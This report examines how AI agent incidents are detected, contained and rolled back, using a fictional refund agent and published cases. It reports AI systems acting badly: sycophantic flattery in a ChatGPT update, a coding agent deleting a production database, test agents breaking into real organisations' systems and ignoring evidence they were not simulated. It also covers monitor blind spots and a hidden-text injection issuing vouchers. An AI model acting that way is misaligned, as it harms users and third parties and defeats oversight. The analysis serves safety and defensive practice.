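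*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, describes an orderly stop in which the agent makes no further changes, holds or cancels queued operations, saves its position, reports that it has paused and waits for explicit permission to resume. At the refund agent's pace, a five-minute wind-down would let through about two more wrong payments, which may be acceptable in exchange for tidy records. With larger payments, it would be better to cut access at once and sort out the half-finished orders by hand.

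Staff can't rely on the agent to stop itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends controls outside the agent's own reasoning, from slowing it down to shutting it off. A stop must also reach any work the agent has delegated, so *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls for a reliable record of those processes. Often it is enough to remove the agent's access to one connected system, and Meghnagi and colleagues recommend being able to do this within minutes, without redeploying the whole application. The refund shop did much the same when it switched off only the payment tool.

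### Staged release and triggers

A deployer can limit the harm from a bad version by releasing it in stages. A canary release sends a small but growing share of requests to the new version, while a blue-green release keeps both versions ready and switches all requests at once. Microsoft's *Implement progressive deployment strategies* puts rollback at hours for canary releases and seconds for blue-green releases, but recommends canary releases for checking how an agent behaves at scale.

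A canary release helps only if the alert can go off after fewer errors. With a tenth of the requests, the refund agent would have made about four wrong payments in the 90 minutes before the alert instead of 39. But if the alert needed 39 wrong payments, it would have come after 15 hours, and the shop would have avoided only the six or so wrong payments made during containment. An alert should therefore compare the new version's error rate with the old version's rather than waiting for a fixed total.

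Microsoft's *Automate rollback procedures* gives typical triggers for an automatic rollback, with a response time of 5 minutes if errors exceed twice their normal rate and 4 to 6 hours if scores on a quality evaluation fall by more than 5%. The error trigger would have missed the refund agent's mistake because every wrong payment went through without a technical error. The quality trigger might have caught it, but after 4 to 6 hours the agent would have made 105 to 158 wrong payments.

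The shop needs a trigger tied to the harm itself, such as refunds with no matching parcel. Suppose two of these occur in a normal half-hour, and the shop removes the payment tool whenever there are eight within half an hour. If normal cases arrive at random, a false alarm would occur about once every 19 days of round-the-clock operation. On that Tuesday, the count would have reached eight about 15 minutes after the first wrong payment, when about seven wrong payments had been made. A lower threshold would catch the fault sooner but interrupt the agent more often. Removing one tool is easy to reverse, so its trigger can be more sensitive than the trigger for a full shutdown.

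### Measuring rollback in a drill

A deployer that has never had a serious incident can still measure its response. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly discussion exercises, as well as hands-on drills in which staff test containment, check that recovery works and time the response. Only the drills produce measured response times. *Agent SRE*, a Microsoft software package for keeping agents reliable, includes nine templates for deliberately introducing faults.

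The refund shop could run a drill as follows:

1. In a copy of the system with invented customers, deploy a version with a known fault. The log will then contain the exact time of the first harmful action.
2. Send alerts through the usual channel to whoever is on duty.
3. Count the agent as contained only when a test payment fails and the queue is empty.
4. Count the rollback as complete only when every running copy uses the old version and a false entry planted in memory has gone.
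5. Repeat the drill at night and when the most experienced engineer is away, and report the slowest result as well as the typical one.

People respond faster when they expect a drill, so drill times are probably too short, especially for detection. The mechanical steps are easier to measure fairly. The shop could also time a switch to the previous version in the live system during a quiet hour, if that version is still safe to run.

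### Published response targets

Few organisations publish response targets for agents. Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow*, which accompanies its agent governance toolkit, allows 15 minutes for triage and sets deadlines of one hour for critical incidents, four hours for high-severity ones, 24 hours for medium and a week for low. The Coalition for Secure AI's framework describes five phases but sets no deadlines for detection, containment or rollback.

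| Coalition's phase | Microsoft's target | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | None | Not applicable |
| Detection and analysis | Triage within 15 minutes of detection; none for detection itself | Detected in 90 minutes, classified 8 minutes later |
| Containment | 1 hour for critical incidents | 15 minutes |
| Eradication and recovery | No separate target | Rollback in 60 minutes, recovery in 72 hours |
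| Post-incident activities | None | Not applicable |

The Coalition mentions rollback under both containment and eradication, so timing its phases would not produce a separate rollback time.

Microsoft's scheme classes unauthorised payments as critical. The shop met both targets that applied to it, but 39 of the 46 wrong payments went out before timing for either had begun. Microsoft's post-incident review template also starts its timeline at detection, so a deployer should add a line for the first harmful action.

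Choosing the wrong severity level can be expensive. The clerk who refused a payment at 10:30 thought it was a one-off. Under Microsoft's scheme, that might be a medium incident, meaning an anomaly with no confirmed harm. A 24-hour deadline would have left time for more than 600 wrong payments at that morning's pace. Microsoft's document also needs to be used with care because it cites Article 62 of the AI Act for incident reports, but the final text covers these in Article 73. It also matches ASI09 with failed audit trails and ASI10 with excessive use of resources, but both codes have different meanings in OWASP's list.

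A deployer can derive its own target from the harm it is prepared to accept:

longest acceptable exposure = acceptable number of harmful actions ÷ harmful actions per minute

If the shop's board would tolerate ten wrong payments, staff would have about 23 minutes at that Tuesday's pace to detect and contain the fault. Containment took 15 minutes, which leaves eight for detection. The shop would need a faster alert, a quicker way to remove the payment tool, or a limit on how many refunds the agent can pay per minute.

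## What published incident reports show about detection and rollback times

Drills measure how fast staff respond to a planted fault. For real incidents, few organisations publish enough timing data to work out how long each stage took. The table covers cases from 2025 and 2026 with unusually detailed reports, most of them first-hand. A dash means the reports give no time.

| Incident | First harmful action | Who noticed, and when | Harm stopped | Restored | Longest known interval |
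|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT update | 24 April 2025 | OpenAI's staff, partly from user feedback, by 27 April | Partly, late on 27 April | Old version back around 29 April | Detection, about 3 days |
| DataTalks.Club deletion | 26 February 2026, about 23:00 | The engineer running the agent, within the hour | Nothing left to stop | 27 February, about 22:00 | Recovery, about 23 hours |
| Hugging Face break-in, victim's side | 9 to 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face's monitoring, by 13 July | 13 July, 14:14 UTC | Servers rebuilt by 16 July | – |
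| Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's side | 9 to 11 July 2026 | OpenAI's monitoring on 19 July; staff made the link on 20 July | From 19 July, 17:37 UTC | – | Detection, 8 to 11 days |
| Anthropic, three incidents | April 2026 for the earliest | Anthropic's staff, 24 July | Before anyone noticed | – | Detection, about 3 months |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | Anthropic's staff, August | Before anyone noticed | – | Detection, 6 to 8 months |

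In most of these cases, noticing the harm took longer than anything staff did about it afterwards.

### A ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. The incident is a rare example of a model rollback with published dates, although it did not involve an agent, since the model only gave answers.

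According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release of the GPT-4o update began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. All free users had the old version by Tuesday, while paid users were still waiting, according to a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

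Detection therefore took about three days, partial containment a few hours and rollback about two days. Changing the instructions first made sense because it was much quicker than replacing the model. The rollback could not undo earlier conversations or the decisions people had made because of them.

VentureBeat (2025) reported that users complained widely before the rollback. OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it watched but doesn't say when the first complaints reached its staff. If they arrived on Friday, the delay came from interpreting them, and a faster alert would not have helped much.

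Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its automated tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good. None of those tests tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI later said the decision was wrong. A normal incident timeline would leave out the testers' warning because it came before the first harm. A deployer could add a field for the earliest warning, whether or not anyone acted on it.

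### A coding agent's deletion at DataTalks.Club

At about 23:00 on 26 February 2026, the coding agent Claude Code ran a command that deleted the production database and servers of DataTalks.Club, a platform for online data courses. Alexey Grigorev, who was using the agent to move another website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, gives a timeline in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (alexeyondata, 2026). After the command ran, he found that the platform was down.

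Grigorev's timeline puts the deletion and the discovery in the same hour, so detection probably took minutes. By then there was nothing left to contain, and reverting to an earlier version of the agent would not have recovered the data. The automatic backups had disappeared along with the database. AWS staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see in his account, and the platform was back online at about 22:00 the next day, 23 hours after the deletion. However, he also writes that AWS restored the copy exactly 24 hours after the deletion. He evidently rounded his times, so an incident register that uses them should not give durations to the minute.

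Grigorev spent most of those hours waiting for AWS. He upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his cloud costs, and got a reply in about 40 minutes, but AWS's internal team had to do the restoration. If AWS had kept no copy, the records of older courses would have been permanently lost.

Grigorev was watching the agent that evening and stopped it once, when it began to create resources that should already have existed. When it later announced that it would run the destructive command, he let it continue because the explanation sounded logical. Even immediate detection can't limit the damage when a single command does all of it.

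He has since set up a nightly test that restores the latest backup to a new database and checks that it is readable. Each restore takes 20 to 30 minutes, so he knows roughly how long a restore would take in an incident. The test also leaves a recent copy ready to start. A deployer that runs a similar test could report its own restore time to its board instead of assuming that its backups work.

### The Hugging Face break-in from both sides

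The July 2026 break-in has two timelines, one for the victim and one for the company whose agents were responsible.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts, but does not give the hour of detection. A summary of the company's later technical report, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, puts the agents' first action at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and their last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after staff had cut off network access. That is an exposure of about four and a half days, but the first action may not have been the first harmful one. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed, and OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems from 11 July. Counting from that date would shorten the exposure to about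 two and a half days.

Much of this happened over a weekend. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests that weekend cover had been a problem, though Hugging Face doesn't say so.

Staff used AI agents to analyse the attack log and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days. They had first tried commercial models, but the safety filters blocked real attack material, so they switched to an open-weight model on their own servers. A deployer can test in a drill whether its analysis tools will process such material.

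On the other side, OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

- 27 June: A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in a cybersecurity test. On-call staff investigated and advised that the test could continue.
- 5 July: A second alert led staff to take an affected internal system offline. Testing resumed on 7 July.
- 17 July: OpenAI, which was a Hugging Face customer, read about the break-in and asked whether its own data was affected.
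- 19 July: A third alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began to stop the tests at 17:37.
- 20 July: Staff found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced after the break-in, which connected the two investigations. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day.
- 23 July: OpenAI had shut down all the work it then knew of that used the model family involved.
- 29 July: Staff found one more version of the model running and shut it down.

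OpenAI's detection time depends on which events mark the start and end. It took 11 days from the agents' first action on 9 July to the link with Hugging Face on 20 July, and about eight from the compromise on 11 July to the third alert. The first alert came 12 days before the agents' first action at Hugging Face. It concerned earlier behaviour, so it doesn't count as detection of the break-in, but it gave OpenAI a chance to prevent it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Staff saw a symptom but underestimated it.

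Containment time is just as ambiguous, and could reasonably be reported as under six hours or as ten days. Staff began to stop the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes after the third alert, and OpenAI's timeline lists further unauthorised actions in between. If containment means that no copy of the model could do more harm, it took ten days, about as long as detection.

OpenAI shut down the models rather than returning the agents to an earlier version, and it rebuilt its own compromised systems. Hugging Face rebuilt servers and replaced credentials. New credentials make the stolen ones useless, but neither company could undo the agents' access to internal data.

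In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. It also credited Hugging Face with stopping the agents on Hugging Face's systems. Only the later report shows that Hugging Face acted about six days before OpenAI's third alert. Early statements can therefore be accurate about who detected an incident but leave the order of detection unclear.

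### Incidents that Anthropic found months later

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own past test runs, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review began on Thursday 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By Friday it had identified three incidents in which models had gained access to real organisations' systems. The earliest happened in April, so it went undetected for between 85 and 114 days.

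The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the incidents either. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations on Monday 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents, and was still working with those two on repairs when it published. Victims that are unaware of an incident can't start repairs until someone tells them, so a deployer whose agent may harm outsiders should also record when it informed them.

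Stopping the tests in July could not reduce the harm from these runs, which had ended long before. Each had lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one incident, a public software registry's own security system removed a malicious package about an hour after a model uploaded it, but 15 systems had already run the package.

A fourth incident, from January, became known in August. Anthropic said in September that its first search had missed a set of records, which staff found while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. The company then widened its search to about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. This search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

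It is reassuring that the search method found all four known incidents, but four is a small test. The 95% interval for the share of such incidents it would miss still runs up to 49%. Anthropic also knew about these four beforehand, and incidents that nobody has found may be harder to spot.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had wrongly believed that their surroundings were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models had disregarded evidence to the contrary and acted recklessly. A register should therefore keep both the first and corrected explanations, with their dates, as it does for times.

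Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents from the July report. Its new live blocking monitors reliably detected the behaviour, but a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed one incident because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. A detection drill should therefore include a planted fault with a plausible excuse.

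### What a handful of cases can show

Detection times in these cases range from minutes to about eight months, so an average would mean very little. The cases suggest that detection time depends heavily on how visible the harm is. A missing website is obvious, and a change in ChatGPT's tone reached hundreds of millions of users, some of whom complained, but unauthorised access to data can leave no sign that an ordinary user would see. Deployers could therefore focus monitoring on actions whose victims are unlikely to notice the harm.

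The cases can't show which organisation responds best. Anthropic's detection times were far longer than Grigorev's, but he had to notice that his own platform was down, while Anthropic had to find seven runs among many thousands. The cases also can't serve as a benchmark, because the organisations chose what to publish. Some had particular reasons to publish: Hugging Face had many users to inform, and OpenAI's update had already drawn public complaints.

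Three kinds of incident rarely or never get a public report. Some go unnoticed, as Anthropic's incident would have if the company had not searched for it. Others end so quickly that staff see no reason to write about them. Many harm only a few customers, whom the company compensates privately, as the refund shop probably would. Omitting unnoticed incidents makes published detection times look too short, but omitting quickly caught ones makes them look too long, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

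First-hand reports are still worth finding. Wang and colleagues could confirm only 168 of their 253 incident records as originally recorded, and 29 of the 199 incidents they analysed relied on news coverage alone. A wrong date has little effect on classifying a failure, but it can make a calculated detection time badly wrong.

### Sinch's survey of rollbacks

Surveys can reach companies that never publish their failures. In May, Sinch (2026) announced a survey about AI agents that communicate with customers. The rollback rates in that survey were 74% for enterprises overall and 81% for those with fully mature guardrails.

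Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026) describes a sample of 2,527 decision-makers in ten countries and six industries. All were responsible for AI communications strategy at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, and a third were top executives. An independent panel recruited them, and Sinch commissioned and paid for the research. The sample excluded organisations that neither used nor planned to use AI for customer communications.

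The survey asked whether an organisation had ever rolled back or shut down a deployed agent because of a governance failure. Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) gives the answers:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes, because personal data leaked | 31% |
| Yes, because of invented answers or a risk to the brand | 21% |
| Yes, because nobody could audit the agent | 17% |
| Yes, for another governance reason | 6% |
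| No | 23% |
| Don't know | 3% |

The question has no time limit and doesn't distinguish a two-minute rollback from a permanent shutdown. It also doesn't cover how many agents the organisation runs or how long the failure lasted. The 74% is therefore the share of organisations that have withdrawn an agent at least once, and is weak evidence of how often agents fail.

Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) reports that 74% of organisations that had deployed agents had withdrawn one, but the press release refers to 74% of enterprises. Only 62% of the sample had agents live. If the 74% applies to that group, about 46% of the organisations surveyed have withdrawn an agent. Sinch's newsletter, *The rollback rate is the wrong metric*, similarly misstates a share when it attributes 17% of rollbacks to missing audit trails. In the table, the 17% is a share of all answers, which makes it about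 23% of the rollbacks.

Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure, concludes in *Infrastructure is where the race gets decided* (2026) that such infrastructure is the problem. It also reports that 91% of enterprises with a rollback have considered or are considering a new provider. The main evidence for its conclusion is a correlation of 0.52 between satisfaction with infrastructure and confidence in deploying AI, the strongest of 4,656 pairs of variables. But the same survey found that confident organisations had rolled back agents about as often as others, so the correlation does not show that better infrastructure prevents failures.

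### Does a higher rollback rate mean better detection?

Sinch attributes the 81% to better monitoring. In the newsletter, Gunnar Grosch, who works for Sinch, suggests that organisations with no rollbacks probably have failures just as often without knowing it. He cites a LinkedIn poll in which half the respondents thought they would need days or weeks to discover a failure, or would hear of it from a customer. The respondents were guessing, and the survey did not measure undetected failures, so neither the poll nor the survey can confirm his claim.

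The idea is still plausible. Anthropic would have reported no incidents if it had not searched for them. In the survey, 77% of technical leaders reported rollbacks, compared with 69% of business leaders, perhaps because people closer to the systems know more. But this eight-point difference between roles is larger than the seven-point gap between the mature group and the average. If technical leaders were also more likely to call their guardrails mature, that could explain some of the seven-point gap.

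Running more agents could produce the same gap, even with no difference in monitoring or in how well each agent works. If each agent has a 34% chance of ever being withdrawn, 71% of organisations with three agents will have withdrawn at least one, compared with 81% of those with four. Keeping agents in service longer has the same effect. Sinch found that in financial services, each step up in guardrail maturity doubled the likelihood of being at the most advanced stage of deployment, so organisations with mature guardrails may well have had more opportunities to fail.

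The rollback may also have come before the guardrails matured. A company that leaks customer data and withdraws its agent has a strong reason to invest in guardrails, and a year later it may describe them as fully mature. Because the survey covered rollbacks at any time in the past, it would count that company as a mature organisation with a rollback. The dates of each rollback and major guardrail change would have helped to separate cause from effect.

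Organisations can also differ in how readily they act on the faults they notice. After noticing the same leak, one company might withdraw the agent while another edits its instructions. Sinch attributes France's 90% rollback rate partly to enforcement by the national data protection regulator, which would make companies quicker to withdraw an agent rather than better at noticing faults.

The figures by industry give the detection theory little support. Technology companies, which one might expect to have the best monitoring, had the lowest rate, at 66%, while professional services had the highest, at 85%. But technology companies may also build better agents, which would lower their rate even as better monitoring raised it.

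Sinch's interpretation is inconsistent. In the press release, Daniel Morris argues that the most mature teams would roll back less if governance were the solution, but also that their higher rollback rate reflects better monitoring and control. If better monitoring and control explain the higher rate, it is not evidence that governance fails, which undermines his first argument.

A rollback rate combines three things:

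rollbacks per release = failures per release × share of failures noticed × share of noticed failures that lead to a rollback

Four invented companies show how these can hide each other:

| Company | Failures per 100 releases | Share noticed | Share rolled back once noticed | Rollbacks per 100 releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40% | 50% | 4 |
| B | 10 | 80% | 50% | 4 |
| C | 20 | 80% | 50% | 8 |
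| D | 20 | 40% | 100% | 8 |

A and B have the same rollback rate, although B's releases fail half as often as A's. C's rollback rate is twice A's because C detects more failures, as Sinch would predict. D has the same rollback rate as C but detects no more failures than A.

A deployer can separate these factors in its own data. Drills with planted faults can be used to estimate the share of failures that staff notice, and the incident register shows what share of noticed failures led to a rollback. Company C could divide its eight rollbacks by 0.8 and then by 0.5 to estimate 20 failures. Staff probably notice more during a drill than on an ordinary day, so the true number is likely to be higher.

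Detection times and harm per incident help explain a change in the number of rollbacks. If rollbacks double after the refund shop changes its monitoring, and the typical fault now causes five wrong payments before the alert instead of 39, the monitoring has probably improved. If the typical fault still causes 39, the shop has more likely released worse versions or become quicker to withdraw them.

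Even a well-measured rollback rate leaves out some of the worst failures. Of the incidents in the first table, only the ChatGPT update ended with a return to an earlier version. A deployer that counted only rollbacks would not have recorded the deleted database or the months of undetected access to other companies' systems.

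## A worked quarterly safety report

Other measures have gaps too, as rollback counts do, so a quarterly report needs several measures, each paired with a check that would expose a misleading result. The example below covers a later quarter at the fictional refund shop, after staff corrected the instruction that matched customers by surname and postcode.

| Measure | Count | Result | 95% interval |
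|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate | 1,500 escalations in 50,000 tasks | 3.0% | 2.9% to 3.2% |
| Review precision, from a sample of escalations | 24 dangerous actions in 100 | 24% | 17% to 33% |
| Review recall | 170 of 200 planted dangerous actions stopped | 85% | 79% to 89% |
| Harm in a sample of actions that nobody stopped | 0 in 500 | 0% | Up to 0.6% |
| Incident rate | 4 in 50,000 tasks | 0.8 per 10,000 | 0.2 to 2.0 |
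| Each of the eight ASI categories with no incidents | 0 in 50,000 tasks | 0 | Up to 0.6 per 10,000 |
| Detection time | 4 incidents | Median 2 h 50 min, longest 9 days | – |
| Containment within the board's 30-minute limit | 3 of 4 incidents | 75% | 30% to 95% |

The planted actions were invented refund requests of all sizes. The shop ran them through a copy of the system, and any payments the copy held for review appeared in the clerks' normal queue. The 85% is therefore the recall of the whole process, not just of the clerks.

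All four incidents were level 2 on the shop's severity scale:

| Incident | Codes | Harm | Detection | Containment | Rollback | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent repeats payments after a restart | ASI02, LLM03:2026 | 11 payments | 6 min | 4 min | Not applicable; weakness closed in 1 day | 3 days |
| New version ignores discounts and refunds too much | ASI02, LLM03:2026 | 31 payments | 40 min | 12 min | 35 min | 20 days |
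| Hidden text in a message makes the agent issue vouchers | ASI01, LLM01:2026 | 9 vouchers | 5 h | 25 min | Not applicable; weakness closed in 2 days | 4 h |
| New version emails order details to the wrong customers | ASI02, LLM02:2026 | 212 customers | 9 days | 50 min | 70 min | Open, more than 6 days |

The page ends with two lines of text. The first lists changes that could have affected the figures, and in this report it records two new versions of the agent and no change to the €200 limit. The second states the decision the board needs to make this quarter, which is whether to pay for a check on outgoing emails.

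### Intervals for recall and incident rates

Another 200 planted actions would probably not give exactly 170 stops, even if the agent and reviewers stayed the same. A 95% interval accounts for this random variation. If the shop repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true recall.

For a share, such as recall, the shop uses the Wilson interval. It contains every true value that a standard statistical test would not rule out, given the result. NIST's *Confidence intervals* gives the formula, where p is the observed share, n the number of trials and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

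limits = (p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

For 170 stops in 200, the Wilson interval is (0.850 + 0.010 ± 0.050) ÷ 1.019, or 79% to 89%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), gives almost the same answer here but is unreliable for small samples. If reviewers stopped 19 of 20 planted actions, the simple formula would put recall between 85% and an impossible 105%, while the Wilson interval would be 76% to 99%. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) found the simple formula less reliable than textbooks suggest and recommended the Wilson interval as one of two options for small samples.

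Incidents need a different method because they are rare events across many tasks. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when events occur independently at a constant average rate. For four incidents, the lower 95% confidence limit is the quarterly average at which four or more would occur in only 2.5% of quarters, and the upper limit is the average at which four or fewer would occur in only 2.5%. McGill University's *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* gives these limits as 1.09 and 10.24. These are limits for 50,000 tasks, so dividing by five gives 0.2 to 2.0 incidents per 10,000 tasks. In a spreadsheet, the limits are CHISQ.INV(0.025, 8) ÷ 2 and CHISQ.INV(0.975, 10) ÷ 2. For a count of c, the 8 becomes 2c and the 10 becomes 2(c + 1).

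The true rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.5 times the reported rate. That range is probably too narrow, because incidents are not fully independent. For example, one careless release can cause two or three in the same week.

### Categories with no incidents

Eight of the ten ASI categories had no incidents this quarter, but their risk may still be above zero. If each task has a probability p of causing an incident, the probability of no incidents in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so 3 ÷ n is an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on the risk. For 50,000 tasks, this limit is 0.6 incidents per 10,000 tasks.

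Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, but only for samples of more than 30. The rule gives a one-sided limit. A two-sided 95% interval, like the others on the page, would have an upper limit of 3.69 ÷ n, or about 0.7 per 10,000.

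A board should not add these limits together. The eight categories together also had no incidents in 50,000 tasks, so the limit for the whole group is still 0.6 per 10,000. Adding the eight limits would give 4.8 per 10,000, more than twice the upper limit for all incidents combined. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several risks in this way compounds the rule's pessimism.

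The rule also assumes that staff would have noticed an incident. For medical trials that report no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The shop's two figures for harm that nobody stopped differ in this way. Staff examined 500 actions closely and found no harm, which still allows a failure rate of up to 0.6%. If the agent took as many consequential actions per task all quarter as it did on the bad Tuesday, it took about 83,000, and the sample can't rule out that about 500 of them were harmful.

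Customer complaints cannot replace such a sample because they are voluntary reports. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says that regulatory guidance also rejects using voluntary reports to estimate the rates of drug side effects.

### A rise from four incidents to nine

Suppose the agent handles another 50,000 tasks in the next quarter and has nine incidents. The rate has more than doubled, and someone on the board will want to know what went wrong. It may be nothing new. If the risk had stayed the same, each of the 13 incidents would have been equally likely to fall in either quarter, like the toss of a coin. McGill University's *Inferences regarding a single event rate parameter* describes the resulting test, which adds up the probabilities of nine or more heads in 13 tosses and doubles the total to allow for a change in either direction:

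p = 2 × (715 + 286 + 78 + 13 + 1) ÷ 8,192 ≈ 0.27

If the underlying incident rate had not changed, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven in about 27% of such pairs of quarters, so the rise is weak evidence of change. The data don't establish that the rate was stable either, because the 95% interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.6 to 10, or from a 40% fall to a tenfold rise. Starting from four incidents, the count would have to reach 13 before p fell below 0.05.

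More data would help. If each rate held for a year, the comparison would be 16 incidents against 36, with a p-value of about 0.008. But the board doesn't need to wait two years for that, because staff can read nine incident reports in an afternoon. Whatever the p-value, if five of the nine incidents have the same cause, the shop has a problem to fix.

If the task volume differs between quarters, an incident is no longer equally likely to fall in either one. With 100,000 tasks in the second quarter, we would expect two-thirds of the incidents there, and nine out of 13 is very close to that.

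### Why the mean detection time misleads

The four detection times are 6 minutes, 40 minutes, 5 hours and 9 days. Their mean is about 55 hours, although staff detected three of the four incidents within 5 hours. The median, halfway between the two middle values, is 2 hours 50 minutes. It describes a typical incident better, but it would be the same if the email leak had taken 90 days to detect instead of 9. With so few incidents, the report should print all the times and draw attention to the longest.

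Durations are often this lopsided. InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations* describes the 2021 report from the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), which collects public reports of software failures. In that report, 53% of incidents were resolved within two hours, while a small number took far longer.

#### Google's simulation

Many software teams track mean time to repair (MTTR) to see whether they are improving. The best-known test of this practice is Štěpán Davidovič's *Incident Metrics in SRE*, which Google published in 2021. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. Davidovič used incident data from three companies, which had 173, 103 and 609 incidents in 2019, according to Nash's *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (2022).

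Davidovič simulated a company that buys a product to shorten its incidents. Each run compared two random sets of incidents, with every duration in one set cut by 10%. The mean duration was still longer with the product in 38% of runs for the first company, 40% for the second and 20% for the third, as Blameless' *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For* reports. The third company's results were better because it had the most incidents. When Davidovič ran the simulation without the product, the mean often appeared to improve or worsen a great deal.

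Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) shows how such a false trend might look in a monthly report. It simulates 25 incidents for each month, all drawn from a single distribution with a mean of 15 minutes and a very long tail. Over the first year, the monthly mean started below 5 minutes, jumped to about 12, drifted back down and then rose sharply in December. A manager could easily have found a reason for each of these changes, even though they were all due to chance and the underlying distribution stayed the same.

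#### Later replies

In *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, VOID founder Courtney Nash repeated the 10% test on VOID's public reports and found that even a company with thousands of incidents sometimes got the wrong answer. She also objects that the start and end of an incident are partly matters of opinion, and would rather count the people and teams that had to get involved.

*Measuring Incident Duration* accepts that the mean is misleading but argues against giving up on durations altogether. Its author ran a new simulation with the geometric mean, which reduces the pull of very long incidents by averaging the logarithms of the durations. For the refund shop's detection times, it is 2 hours 55 minutes, close to the median. The simulation counted a success only when the improvement was statistically significant:

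| True cut in duration | Incidents in each group | Runs that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 8% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 47% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 96% |
| 25% | 100 | 36% |
| 50% | 100 | 98% |

Davidovič suggested the geometric mean could work with 500 or more incidents. The reply puts the figure nearer 4,000, partly because it required detection in 95% of runs. Both agree that most organisations can't detect small improvements. Davidovič thought incident duration would have to fall by something like 80% for the change to be detectable, whereas the reply finds that halving it is enough with 100 incidents before the change and 100 after.

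At four incidents a quarter, the refund shop would need more than 12 years to collect 200. Its detection times also vary far more than the simulated durations, so even with 200 incidents it might miss a real halving of those times. It can learn much more from drills, which can repeat the same planted fault as often as it likes.

The mean is still in use despite all this. In a podcast that Google (2026) recorded at a conference of reliability engineers, the guests complained that a keynote speaker had brought MTTR back. One guest, Colette Alexander, added that a ten-minute incident can hurt a business more than a three-week one. The shop's incident table therefore has a column for harm, where the vouchers that went undetected for five hours look less serious than the overpayments that staff caught in 40 minutes.

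### Incidents that are still open

Staff were still dealing with the email leak at the end of the quarter, so its recovery time was "more than 6 days". The other three incidents took 4 hours, 3 days and 20 days. Leaving out the open incident gives a median of 3 days, which is too low. Treating it as finished on day 6 gives 4.5 days, the lowest the median can be. If it takes more than 20 days, the median will be 11.5 days. The report therefore gives the median as "between 4.5 and 11.5 days".

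With a few dozen incidents, the shop could use the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends. Each time an incident closes, the analyst looks at all the incidents still under observation at that age and multiplies the share still open by the fraction of them that did not close. After 3 days, the share of the shop's incidents still open is 3/4 × 2/3, or 50%. The email leak drops out of the calculation on day 6 but does not count as repaired.

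The incident count is also provisional. If the email leak had begun a week before the end of the quarter, nobody would have known about it when the report went to the board. Each report should therefore restate the previous quarter's count to include any incidents discovered since.

### Checks, owners and triggers

Quarterly figures arrive too late to stop an incident, so the triggers that pause or roll back the agent have to run on live data wherever possible. The report can then record how often each trigger fired and whether staff acted on it.

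| Measure | Denominator | Paired check | Who acts | Trigger and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate | Tasks | Review precision; harm in a sample of unstopped actions | Operations manager | Rate halves or doubles in a week with no recorded change: hold new releases and read a sample |
| Review recall | Planted dangerous actions | Review precision | Head of the clerks' team | Lower limit of the interval falls below 75%: lower the €200 limit until a retest |
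| Incident rate | 10,000 tasks | Severity; share of planted faults that staff notice | Board | Any level 3 or 4 incident: pause the tool involved at once |
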